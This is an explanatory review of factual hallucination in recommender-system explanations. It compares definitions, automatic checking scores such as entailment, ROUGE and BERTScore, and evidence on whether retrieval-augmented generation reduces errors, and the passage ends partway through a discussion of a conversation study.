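# Factual hallucination in generated explanations and whether retrieval-augmented generation reduces it

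## What counts as a factual error in a generated explanation

A recommender system picks items for a person from a large catalogue of, for example, hotels, restaurants, films or clothes. Many of these systems also show a reason for the pick, and over the past decade researchers have built models that write the reason in a sentence or two of ordinary English. These explanations are usually fluent, but some describe a hotel in ways that no guest ever did, an error called factual hallucination. A popular remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives existing texts about the item before it writes. Whether this works depends a good deal on what counts as an error, which researchers have defined in several ways.

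### The task, and one hotel

*Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2022) defines the task in the usual way, as learning to predict a user's rating of an item and generate a text explaining that rating. In the training data, each pair of user and item comes with the user's actual rating and review, and the review is treated as the correct explanation.

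*Towards Trustworthy Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Xie, 2023), a thesis that includes the same work, illustrates the task with a hotel. PRAG, a retrieval-based system, has predicted a good rating and has to generate an explanation for it from three existing reviews, four keywords (incredible, beautiful, view, floor) and the question "What was great?" One review praises the city views from the rooftop pool, another suggests that the pool makes the hotel stand out, and the third calls the pool "just fabulous". PRAG generates the explanation "Rooftop pool- you get an amazing view of the city with unspoiled views".

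The three reviews support most of this explanation. There is a pool on the roof, and people like the view from it. But none of the reviews says the view is unspoiled, so that claim could be false. An error of one adjective is easy to miss, which is part of why such errors are hard to count.

### Why reviews stand in for explanations

Most recommendation data lacks the large collection of good explanations that a model would ideally learn from. *Justifying Recommendations using Distantly-Labeled Reviews and Fine-Grained Aspects* (Ni, Li and McAuley, 2019) lists the lack of examples of "good" justifications as one of the basic obstacles in the field. Reviews, however, are plentiful, and each one already comes with a user, an item and a rating. *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2021) uses 320,023 TripAdvisor records, covering 9,765 users and 6,280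 hotels, and about 1.3 million records from the restaurant site Yelp.

Using reviews can also be justified in principle, because a guest who gives five stars and then writes about the pool is, in a sense, explaining the rating. *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?* (2020) describes a body of rating-prediction research that treats reviews this way. The analogy is limited, though, because the guest explains a judgement formed after a stay, while the system has to explain a prediction made before one. The system's grounds for that prediction may have nothing to do with anything a guest would write.

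Much of a review isn't a reason for anything, either. *Personalized Prompt Learning for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2022) reprints a Yelp review of a Hong Kong restaurant that mentions the crispy noodles and tender steak, but also the diner's early doubts about fusion food and the lucky cats by the entrance. To find out how much review text is usable, Ni and colleagues cut Yelp reviews into clause-length segments and removed those that had first-person or third-person pronouns or were very short or very long. Two annotators judged a sample of the remaining segments and accepted 24.8% of them as good justifications.

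Researchers therefore clean the reviews before training on them. The data used in the 2021 paper include only single sentences that name at least one feature of the item, such as the bedroom. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, go further, using a language model to split each review into opinions about single attributes. From a sweater review, they keep the opinions that the material feels cheap, the sizing is accurate and the design is cute, but drop the detail that the sweater was a present for a sister. This removes irrelevant details, but the training target still depends on what one reviewer chose to mention.

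### Why the setup invites invention

To write an explanation, the basic form of PETER, the model in the 2021 paper, receives only an arbitrary code for the user and another for the item. PEPLER, from the 2022 paper, uses the same two inputs. PETER represents each code as a list of 512 numbers, which start out random and are adjusted during training. The input contains no description of the hotel, so anything the model generates about a particular hotel has to come from those numbers and the rest of its learned weights.

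Training works word by word. For each word of the real sentence, the model pays a penalty of

−log p(next word | user, item, words so far)

and training lowers the average penalty. The formula rewards guessing which word the guest wrote next. Truth enters only indirectly, to the extent that guests write true things and the model can tell from two codes which things they wrote. Mostly it can't. A guest who wrote about the bathtub could just as well have written about breakfast. What the model can learn is the sort of thing people say about hotels, with some adjustment for the guest and the hotel, and when it writes, it picks the likeliest word at each step.

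Li and colleagues give an example from TripAdvisor in which a guest praised the spacious rooms and the large tub. PETER generated the explanation "the pool area is nice and the gym is very well equipped", but the guest's sentence doesn't indicate whether the hotel has a pool or a gym.

Xie gives another example, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model (lower means likelier). PETER gave a perplexity of 42.8 to a sentence that correctly placed a Budapest hotel opposite the chain bridge. It gave lower perplexities, 31.4 and 38.7, to two false sentences, one placing the hotel opposite a famous rooftop bar and the other placing it "in my bathtub". This is a single hand-picked case, and perplexity depends on how common the words are as well as on what they say, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Still, a model that accurately represented the hotel's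 location should not give the bathtub sentence a lower perplexity than the correct one.

The training data also create a problem because, as Xie points out, a real review need not follow from the other reviews of the same hotel. A guest may be the first to mention a slow lift, having used it during their stay. A model trained to imitate such reviews learns to add new details too, even though it has no experience of the hotel.

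*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes newer recommenders built on general-purpose language models, which have more information to draw on because they can take in a user's history and the candidate items as text. But these models often lack current knowledge of the catalogue, especially of newly released items, and the survey still lists hallucinated explanations among the open challenges.

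### Four ways to go wrong

Xie and colleagues use "factual hallucination" to cover statements that the available information about the product does not support. If the three pool reviews are the evidence, this includes both a claim they contradict, such as that the hotel's only pool is in the basement, and a claim about something they don't mention, such as that the views are unspoiled.

Researchers on summarization draw a similar distinction, and most later work uses their terms. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the source document and extrinsic when it adds material that the source doesn't contain. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. The hallucination is intrinsic if a summary puts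 the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source says Paris, and extrinsic if a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city is home to Europe's largest rainforest.

Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues count it as intrinsic when a summary calls the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", although the article neither confirms nor denies this. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for general language models, redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data and lets intrinsic hallucination include content that the input merely doesn't support. Under those definitions, "unspoiled views" could be either intrinsic or extrinsic, so "contradicted" and "unmentioned" are safer terms. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the change in definitions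 to the move from single tasks to open-ended generation, and notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

A statement that the source doesn't mention may also be true. One summarizer in the study by Maynez and colleagues dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. They call such a correct addition a "factual hallucination", which is close to the reverse of what Xie and colleagues mean by the phrase. Maynez and colleagues accept additions when the facts are right, but their annotators found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure probably overstates the risk for hotels, because news summaries are full of names and dates, which are easy to get wrong, whereas a model that guesses "comfortable beds" will often be right. Readers of the explanation can't tell which guesses are right, so it makes sense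 to count them all as unsupported.

Whether an explanation counts as supported depends on which reviews it is checked against. Kabongo and Guigue use the review that this particular user wrote about this particular item. Xie and colleagues use all the reviews of the item in the training data. PETER's sentence about the pool and the gym fails the narrower check but might well pass the broader one, if other guests' reviews mention them. The narrower check measures whether the model guessed what this guest cared about. That is worth knowing, but it seems harsh to call a sentence a factual error because one guest chose to write about the tub instead.

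A sentence can also be true but useless. PETER+, a version of PETER that receives a feature word as a hint, generated "the rooms were clean and comfortable" for one hotel. This may be true, but it is also true of thousands of other hotels, so it gives nobody a reason to choose this one. Ni and colleagues give a more specific example from their restaurant data: "Plain cheese quesadilla is very good and very cheap." Being generic is a different fault from hallucination, and a system can reduce one by committing the other. Wang and colleagues describe a related fault, in which an explanation mentions only an item's good points and so gives the reader a false picture even though each statement is true.

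The remaining failure concerns the reason itself. A common way to predict a rating, and the one from which Xie's system starts, is a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + user's tendency + item's tendency + match between user and item

Suppose the average rating on the site is 3.9. The model adds 0.6 because this guest rates generously, 0.3 because the hotel is well liked, and nothing for the match between them, so it predicts 4.8. The explanation below the prediction says that the guest will love the rooftop pool. The reviews support every word of this, but the guest's taste for pools did not affect the prediction. The pool could have affected it only through the hotel's 0.3, and we can't tell from the calculation whether it did.

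### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" in two different senses. Maynez and colleagues call a summary faithful if it keeps to its source document. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In one of their examples, which is close to recommendation, a separate component learns to write explanations by imitating written ones. The results are mainly plausible, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

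The pool sentence under the 4.8 rating is faithful in the summarization sense but not in Jacovi and Goldberg's. An explanation can also be faithful only in their sense. "We recommend this hotel because you rate most hotels highly" would accurately describe the calculation, but no review of the hotel would support it.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a cited document supports an answer and whether the model used that document to produce it. Suppose a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says the same. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed. The output is the same either way, so comparing it with the document can't show which happened. Some earlier work calls agreement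 between answer and document "faithfulness", and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse the two ideas.

A statement is *supported* if it follows from the evidence. Researchers commonly test this with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. An explanation is *faithful to the decision* if it reflects what actually led the system to its output. Xie makes much the same distinction between "factuality" and "faithfulness". Support is much easier to check, because both texts are available to compare. Researchers cannot inspect a model's reasoning directly, so their tests of faithfulness to the decision rely on indirect signs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of these tests an open problem.

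### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation addresses the lack of information in the input. A retriever selects texts from a collection, and a generator uses them to write the explanation. For hotels, the collection can be the reviews already on the site. The system converts each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar meanings get similar numbers, and does the same for the request, which here consists of the guest and the hotel. It then fetches the few reviews closest to the request and adds them to the generator's input. The generator can then draw on what guests have written about this hotel as well as what it learned in training. Readers can also check the explanation against the fetched reviews. Wang and colleagues list the method among the main responses to hallucinated explanations. However, the generator can still add claims that are not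 in the reviews, as "unspoiled" shows. *Beyond a Single Story* (2026) also notes that explanation methods of this kind struggle when an item's reviews are missing or incomplete.

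## How generated text is checked against evidence

A person can check an explanation by looking for each of its claims in the hotel's reviews, but this is slow, and one experiment can produce many explanations. Kabongo and Guigue tested each model on between 22,441 and 42,675 cases in each of five product categories. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automatic scores. Older scores compare the wording of a generated text with something a person wrote. Newer ones estimate whether the generated text follows from the evidence, usually with an entailment model.

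### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities of entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction (the premise makes it false) and neutrality (the premise leaves it open). To check an explanation, researchers use the evidence as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis.

Suppose a hotel guest writes that the pool is on the roof and stays open all winter. Given this text, a good entailment model would assign a high probability to entailment for "The hotel has a pool", to contradiction for "The pool closes in November", and to neutral for "The pool has unspoiled views". The order of the two texts matters, because "The hotel has a pool" doesn't entail that the pool is on the roof.

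Many measures use only the entailment probability, so contradicted claims and unmentioned claims both score near zero. This suits a definition of hallucination that covers both.

Entailment models learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled. The best-known collections are SNLI, which uses image captions, and MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Both consist mainly of single sentences, so they provide little training on long articles or pages of reviews.

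### Why overlap and similarity scores miss errors

BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores for generated text, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference written by a person, so they can rate a false sentence above a true one. If the reference is "the pool is open all winter", the false sentence "the pool is closed all winter" shares five of its six words with the reference, while the true sentence "guests can swim in January" shares none.

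BERTScore is more flexible because it gives credit for paraphrases. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. But "closed" and "open" still count as similar because people use them in similar contexts, so the false sentence again gets a high score.

BERTScore's numbers are also easy to misread. The developers warn on PyPI's *BERTScore* page that good and bad texts get very similar scores with RoBERTa models, one of which is the default for English, even if the ranking is right. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, the unrelated phrases "who are you" and "look at the dogs" get a score of about 0.86. The developers later added an option to rescale the scores, which lowers a score in their example from 0.96 to 0.76.

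Maynez and colleagues give an example of an inaccurate summary with a high overlap score. The BBC had reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summarizer wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", getting the party, the first name and the result wrong. This summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, while the best summarizer in the study averaged 38.4. An accurate summary of the same article scored 66.7, so ROUGE ranked the two correctly, but a reader who saw only the 45.7 could not tell that the summary was wrong.

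### The test on news summaries

Maynez and colleagues collected human judgements to find out which scores track support. They randomly chose 500 BBC articles from a collection that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary by its journalist. Four summarization models each wrote a one-sentence summary of every article, for a total of 2,500 summaries including the journalists' own. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked.

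By this count, between 73.1% and 79.3% of each summarizer's sentences contained a hallucination, as did 76.9% of the journalists' sentences. The journalists' sentences introduce the articles and often include facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so the journalists were probably not making things up. But a summarizer trained on these sentences learns to add facts that aren't in its input, as a model trained on hotel reviews does, and unlike the journalists, it has no reporting to draw them from. The summarizers also misused material from the article in 16.9% to 19.9% of their sentences, compared with 7.4% for the journalists.

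Maynez and colleagues then scored the same summaries automatically. For the entailment score, they trained a classifier on MNLI and used it to estimate whether the article entails the summary. For the question-answering score, they generated questions from the summary and checked whether the article gives the same answers. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the annotators' judgements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

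| Score | Match with "supported by the article" | Match with "factually correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment did more than twice as well as any other score, which is the main reason later researchers, including Xie and colleagues, used entailment models to check recommendations. Still, its score of 0.431 is only a moderate match with the annotators' judgments. The classifier also accepted more sentences than the annotators did, labelling 41.8% of the best summarizer's sentences as entailed, while the annotators found only 26.9% free of hallucination.

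The question-answering score did badly partly because its questions came from the faulty summaries. One summary reported that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed, and the question drawn from it was what type of mine had collapsed. The summary and the article both gave the answer "coal", but this match couldn't confirm that a mine had collapsed because the question presupposed it.

An entailment score can also help to choose between texts. For each article, Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of the four summaries had the highest entailment probability. Of the summaries picked this way, 31.5% had no hallucinations, compared with 26.9% for the best summarizer, but the average ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

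They warn, however, that a system could game the entailment score. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a summarizer that always copied that sentence would get full marks. A hotel recommender could do the same by copying a line from a review or by stating something trivial, such as that the hotel has rooms. They therefore advise combining entailment with a score that compares the text with a human reference.

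### Choosing the unit

Anyone building such a measure has to decide how much text to check at once. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. An entailment model given both texts whole returned an entailment probability of 0.91, so the summary would pass as sound.

They then split both texts into sentences and ran the model on all twelve pairs:

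| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column is the article's best support for that summary sentence. The summary scores 0.67, the average of these three values. The last sentence lowers the score because its highest value is only 0.04. Without it, the summary would score 0.985.

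Laban and colleagues tested the same idea on six collections of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of summary, so guessing gives 50%. An entailment model trained on MNLI got 56.4% with whole texts and 70.3% with sentence pairs. But a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, another collection of labelled pairs, got 72.1% either way. Splitting the text seems to help most when the entailment model is weak on long inputs.

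A checker can also split the evidence too finely. When Laban and colleagues compared whole summaries with single article sentences, the MNLI model's accuracy dropped to 58.7%, because one sentence can rarely support everything in a summary. A hotel explanation that combines points from two reviews would have the same problem if each review had to support all of it.

One sentence can contain several claims. The explanation about the rooftop pool contains at least three: the hotel has a rooftop pool, the pool has an amazing view of the city, and the view is unspoiled. The sentence fails if the reviews have to support all of it, but scores two out of three if each claim counts separately.

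Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026) make the same case for atomic statements in *Rank, Don't Generate*, where each statement gives one opinion about one aspect of an item. Their example of a statement that isn't atomic is "the product is fun and easy to use". If the evidence supports only the claim that the product is fun, neither "supported" nor "unsupported" is correct for the whole sentence.

Splitting a text into atomic statements takes a language model, which makes mistakes. Kabongo and colleagues used one model to extract statements from Amazon reviews and a second to filter the results. People then checked a sample of 75 reviews in each of four product categories. Between 67% and 86% of the statements were atomic before filtering, depending on the category, and between 81% and 94% were atomic after.

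Extraction can also introduce false statements. From one review of a toy, the models produced statements that the toy suits children aged 3 to 5, is too difficult for a 3-year-old and is too easy for a 5-year-old. Such errors become part of the reference that other models' explanations have to match, so an explanation can fail because it disagrees with something the reviewer never wrote.

### Choosing the evidence

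A measure can check an explanation against all of an item's reviews, only the particular user's review, or a list of the item's attributes. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) counts an explanation as hallucinated if it mentions any feature missing from the item's known attributes, for example if it names Spielberg as the director of a Nolan film. Lists work well for directors, materials and prices, but less well for opinions, because few catalogues record whether a view is unspoiled.

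Other kinds of generated review can be checked against the thing they review. *ReviewEval* (Kirtani, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checks AI-written reviews of scientific papers against the papers themselves. In one example of an error, a review praises a paper's use of supervised learning when the paper describes reinforcement learning, a different method.

One procedure checks a review's criticism of a paper by imitating the rebuttal stage of a conference, in which authors reply to reviewers. A language model turns the criticism into a question, such as whether the paper compares its method with existing ones, and breaks the question into smaller ones. For each of these, a retriever finds relevant passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and then fetches the longer sections around them. The language model answers from those sections, combines the answers and writes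 a rebuttal. Finally, a model compares the review with the rebuttal and marks the criticism valid or invalid. This procedure uses retrieval to check text after it is written. If the retriever misses a relevant passage, the model can mark a sound criticism invalid or an unsound one valid.

Kirtani and colleagues applied this to 16 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Reviews from ten AI set-ups scored between 0.60 and 0.78 for factual correctness, while expert reviewers scored 0.90. The sample is small and the models date from 2024, so the size of the gap may not hold for current systems. Mistakes by the checker could also explain part of why the experts scored below 1.0. Some criticisms can't be fully checked against the paper alone. If a reviewer objects that a paper ignores an important earlier result, the checker can confirm from the paper that the result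 is absent but not that it is important.

### Choosing how to combine the scores

Once every statement has been scored against every piece of evidence, the scores must be combined into one number. In their simpler method, Laban and colleagues take the highest score for each statement, so a statement needs only one supporting sentence. Xie and colleagues apply a similar rule to hotels, where an explanation passes if it follows from any one review.

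Using the highest score from any single review makes sense for plain facts but less sense for opinions. One guest's mention is enough to confirm that a hotel has a rooftop pool. But if one guest in a hundred found the pool dirty and the other 99 found it spotless, "the pool is dirty" would still count as fully supported. Adding reviews can also raise the highest score but never lower it, so explanations pass more easily for hotels with many reviews.

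A single high score may also be a mistake by the entailment model. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version of their method that uses all the scores for a summary sentence, sorting them into 50 bands and learning how much weight to give each band. This version had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the version that uses only the highest score.

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the scores for individual statements. An average gives partial credit, so an explanation with one false claim out of four scores 0.75. Under Wang's definition, a single wrong feature makes the whole explanation hallucinated. An average is better for comparing models, but the stricter rule may be more useful to a traveller who would book a hotel because of the one false claim.

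### Statement precision and recall

Kabongo and Guigue break text into atomic statements, check them against the user's own review and average the scores. They measure both precision, the share of generated statements that the review supports, and recall, the share of the review's statements that the generated text covers. Measuring recall guards against text that contains only safe, obvious statements, since "the hotel has rooms" covers very little of what a guest cared about.

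Let e be the reference explanation, with m statements s₁ to sₘ, and let e′ be the generated explanation, with n statements s′₁ to s′ₙ. The main scores, called St2Exp (statement to explanation), use a language model as the judge. If f(s, t) is the judge's score for how well text t supports statement s, then

St2Exp precision = (1/n) × the sum of f(s′ₖ, e) over all generated statements

St2Exp recall = (1/m) × the sum of f(sₗ, e′) over all reference statements

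St2Exp F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Suppose a guest's review, used as the reference, yields five statements: the pool has a view of the city, the staff are friendly, the room is small, breakfast is expensive and the lift is slow. A model generates four: the hotel has a pool, the pool has a view of the city, the staff are friendly and the beds are comfortable. The reference supports the first three, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The generated text covers only the view and the staff, so recall is 2/5, or 0.40. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 / 1.15, or about 0.52. Three generated statements are supported but only two reference statements are covered, because the generated statements about the pool and its view both follow from the same reference statement.

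A second set of scores, StEnt, uses an entailment model and compares statements in pairs. If E(a, b) is the probability that statement b entails statement a, then

StEnt precision = (1/n) × the sum, over generated statements, of the highest E(s′ₖ, sₗ) for any reference statement

StEnt recall = (1/m) × the sum, over reference statements, of the highest E(sₗ, s′ₖ) for any generated statement

StCoh, the coherence score, has the same form but replaces E with E − C, where C is the probability of contradiction. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means more contradiction than entailment. It is meant to separate claims the guest would dispute from claims the guest didn't mention.

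The formula can miss a contradiction because it keeps only the highest value of E − C. Suppose the model had written "the room is spacious". Against the reference statement "the room is small", E might be 0.01 and C might be 0.95, a difference of −0.94. Against "the staff are friendly", E might be 0.01 and C might be 0.02, a difference of −0.01. The model's statement would then score −0.01, even though it contradicts the reference. A statement gets a clearly negative score only if C is well above E for every statement in the reference.

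### Six models and five product categories

Kabongo and Guigue applied these scores to Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones. For each category, they drew up ten topics, such as fit and material for clothes. They had Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, extract the atomic statements from every review and label each one as positive, negative or neutral. This produced about 5.4 million statements, roughly five per review. They used a fixed template to join the statements into a reference explanation, with what the user would appreciate first and what they might dislike second.

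The study covers six models. Att2Seq and NRT are older recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. PETER, CER and PEPLER use the transformer design behind current language models. XRec feeds learned representations of the user and the item into Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. None of the six retrieves reviews when it writes, so the study measures the extent of hallucination but doesn't test whether retrieval reduces it.

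The table gives each model's lowest and highest average across the five categories, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge.

| Model | St2Exp precision | St2Exp recall |
|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4% to 21.0% | 0.3% to 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 23.3% to 28.2% | 18.9% to 23.9% |
| CER | 19.1% to 26.0% | 11.8% to 16.8% |
| PETER | 18.5% to 24.4% | 12.0% to 15.0% |
| PEPLER | 15.7% to 25.6% | 12.5% to 20.8% |
| XRec | 23.0% to 32.9% | 19.1% to 29.9% |

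The highest precision was XRec's 32.88% on sports equipment, which means the user's review did not support about two-thirds of what the model wrote. The lowest was NRT's 4.38% on toys. Scores also varied widely between explanations from the same model, with standard deviations about as large as the averages or larger. The best F1 was only 19.1%, for XRec on clothes, although its average precision and recall there were both close to 29%. The F1 figure is lower because it averages the F1 scores of individual explanations, many of which had some precision but little recall, or the reverse.

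The same models had BERTScore F1 values between 0.81 and 0.90. Kabongo and Guigue present this contrast as their central finding and conclude that models can sound very much like the reference while making claims it doesn't support. Their conclusion is sound, but the contrast is weaker than it looks, because a BERTScore of 0.85 is weak evidence of quality. If they used the default English settings without rescaling, two unrelated sentences would score in about the same range. The template probably raised the scores too, since a model trained on these references can reproduce the standard phrases whatever it writes about the product.

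The entailment model also gave low scores, with StEnt precision between 4.66% and 24.80%, but it ranked the six models differently from the language-model judge. NRT had the highest precision, on the mobile-phone data, but its recall there was only 3.67%. Kabongo and Guigue suggest that a model can inflate its precision by generating a few statements that are common in the data, which low recall would reveal.

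XRec had negative StCoh precision in four of the five categories. Since the formula hides most isolated contradictions, these negative averages suggest either that XRec's statements often contradict the whole reference or that the entailment model misclassifies unrelated statements as contradictory.

A true statement counts against precision if the buyer didn't mention it, so these results don't mean that two-thirds or more of the statements were false. Llama-3-8B's errors in extracting the reference statements lower the scores further, and this study relied on regular manual checks rather than a second model to catch them. The low recall is harder to excuse, because in every category the models missed an average of at least 70% of the reasons buyers gave, whether or not their other claims were true.

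## The case that retrieval reduces hallucination

Models that write from memory alone, like the six that Kabongo and Guigue tested, tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with typical details. Advocates of retrieval propose putting the facts in the model's input so that it doesn't have to recall or guess them.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave the method its name, argues that retrieval makes claims easier to check, because people can read the passages, and easier to correct, because people can edit them. If a hotel closes its pool, someone can change one record, whereas a model with the old fact in its weights needs more training. The paper's generator is tiny by current standards, but later systems still use a retriever to find passages and a generator to write the answer.

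### How the original model works

The collection is a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network called BERT converts each passage z into a list of numbers, d(z), in advance. A second BERT network converts the input x, such as a question, into a list of the same length, q(x). To score a passage, the retriever multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. Unlike a search for matching words, this method, called dense retrieval, can find a passage that answers the question in different words.

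The retriever keeps the few passages with the highest scores and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(z|x) = exp(score of z) / (sum of exp(score) over the passages kept)

The generator is BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters. It reads the input with one passage attached and gives the probability of writing the output y, which is p(y|x,z). It does this for each passage, and the model then adds up the results, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scored higher:

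p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Suppose someone asks where a hotel's pool is, and the retriever returns three reviews with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last two columns show how likely the generator is to give each answer after reading each review.

| Review | Weight | "On the roof" | "In the basement" |
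|---|---|---|---|
| Says the pool is on the roof | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mentions a view from the pool | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Talks only about breakfast | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.73 | 0.06 |

Given only the breakfast review, the generator would have to guess, and in this example it would guess wrong. The other two reviews outweigh that guess.

The same sum also trains the retriever, so nobody has to label which passages are relevant. Training lowers −log p(y|x) for the correct output. If the correct answer is "on the roof", its probability given the first review is 0.90, which is above the overall 0.73, so training raises that review's weight. Its probability given either of the other two reviews is below 0.73, so their weights fall. Of the retriever's two networks, Lewis and colleagues adjusted only the one that encodes the input, because changing the one that encodes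 the passages would have meant encoding them again. The retriever's developers had already trained it to find passages that answer trivia and search questions.

This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that the whole output is based on one passage. Another version, RAG-Token, takes the weighted sum again at every word. Suppose two reviews have equal weight, and one makes the word "rooftop" likely (0.8) and "heated" unlikely (0.1), while the other does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the two words together a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. RAG-Token gives them 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. RAG-Token can therefore combine facts from different passages more easily, including facts that don't belong together.

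### Quiz clues and world leaders

Lewis and colleagues tested writing rather than question answering with a task based on the American quiz show Jeopardy, in which contestants hear a clue and name what it describes. The models received the answer and had to write the clue. Given "Washington", BART without retrieval wrote that the state has the largest number of counties in the US, which is false. With retrieval, the model wrote "It's the only U.S. state named for a U.S. president".

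Human evaluators, who could look things up online, compared 452 pairs of clues, with one clue in each pair from BART and the other from RAG-Token. A clue counted as factual if trusted outside sources could confirm it, and as specific if it was closely tied to its answer.

| Judged on | RAG-Token better | BART better | Both good | Both poor | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 42.7% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
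| Specificity | 37.4% | 16.8% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 20.1% |

Evaluators judged the retrieval model's clue more factual six times as often as they favored the clue from the model without retrieval. This comparison is relative, so it doesn't give an error rate for either model, and the evaluators found neither clue factual in more than a sixth of the pairs.

The RAG models' clues were also less repetitive. Lewis and colleagues measured what share of the three-word runs in each model's output were distinct. For the quiz clues, the share was 32.4% for BART, 46.8% for RAG-Token and 53.8% for RAG-Sequence, compared with 90.0% for clues written by people. For full-sentence answers to search questions, it was 70.7%, 77.8% and 83.5%, compared with 89.6% for people. So on the quiz clues, at least, the RAG models did not become more accurate by repeating a few safe sentences.

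A smaller test provides the clearest evidence that the passages made the difference. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same trained model who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the 2016 copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 copy, it got 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 ones. Only the collection had changed, so it must account for the difference. The test also shows that the answers depend closely on whether the collection is up to date.

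The generator still relied partly on what it had learned in training. In a standard set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This helps when answering factual questions, but in an explanation of a hotel it could produce claims that no review supports.

### Conversation

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) applied retrieval-augmented generation to dialogue, where there may be no question to answer. The study used 22,311 conversations between pairs of people, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. Given the conversation so far, the models generated that person's next reply, either without retrieval or after searching all of Wikipedia.

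One of their measures, Knowledge F1, counts the words that a reply shares with the Wikipedia text the human speaker had used. On topics that were in the training data, BART scored 17.4 without retrieval, 22.5 with RAG-Token, and 29.6 with FiD-RAG, which lets the generator draw on all the passages at once. On new topics, the three scores were 15.0, 20.8 and 27.8. Overlap with the human's actual reply hardly changed, so the improvement was mostly in knowledge rather than in imitating the speaker.

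Knowledge F1 counts shared words and has the same weaknesses as ROUGE, so a higher score isn't always better. In one comparison, human replies scored 35.9, while a model given the exact text the humans had used scored 61.2. The model was evidently copying far more than people do.

The human ratings are more informative. Researchers from the lab that ran the study read 100 replies from each system, all on new topics, and judged whether each reply contained anything false, contained any correct knowledge, and was engaging.

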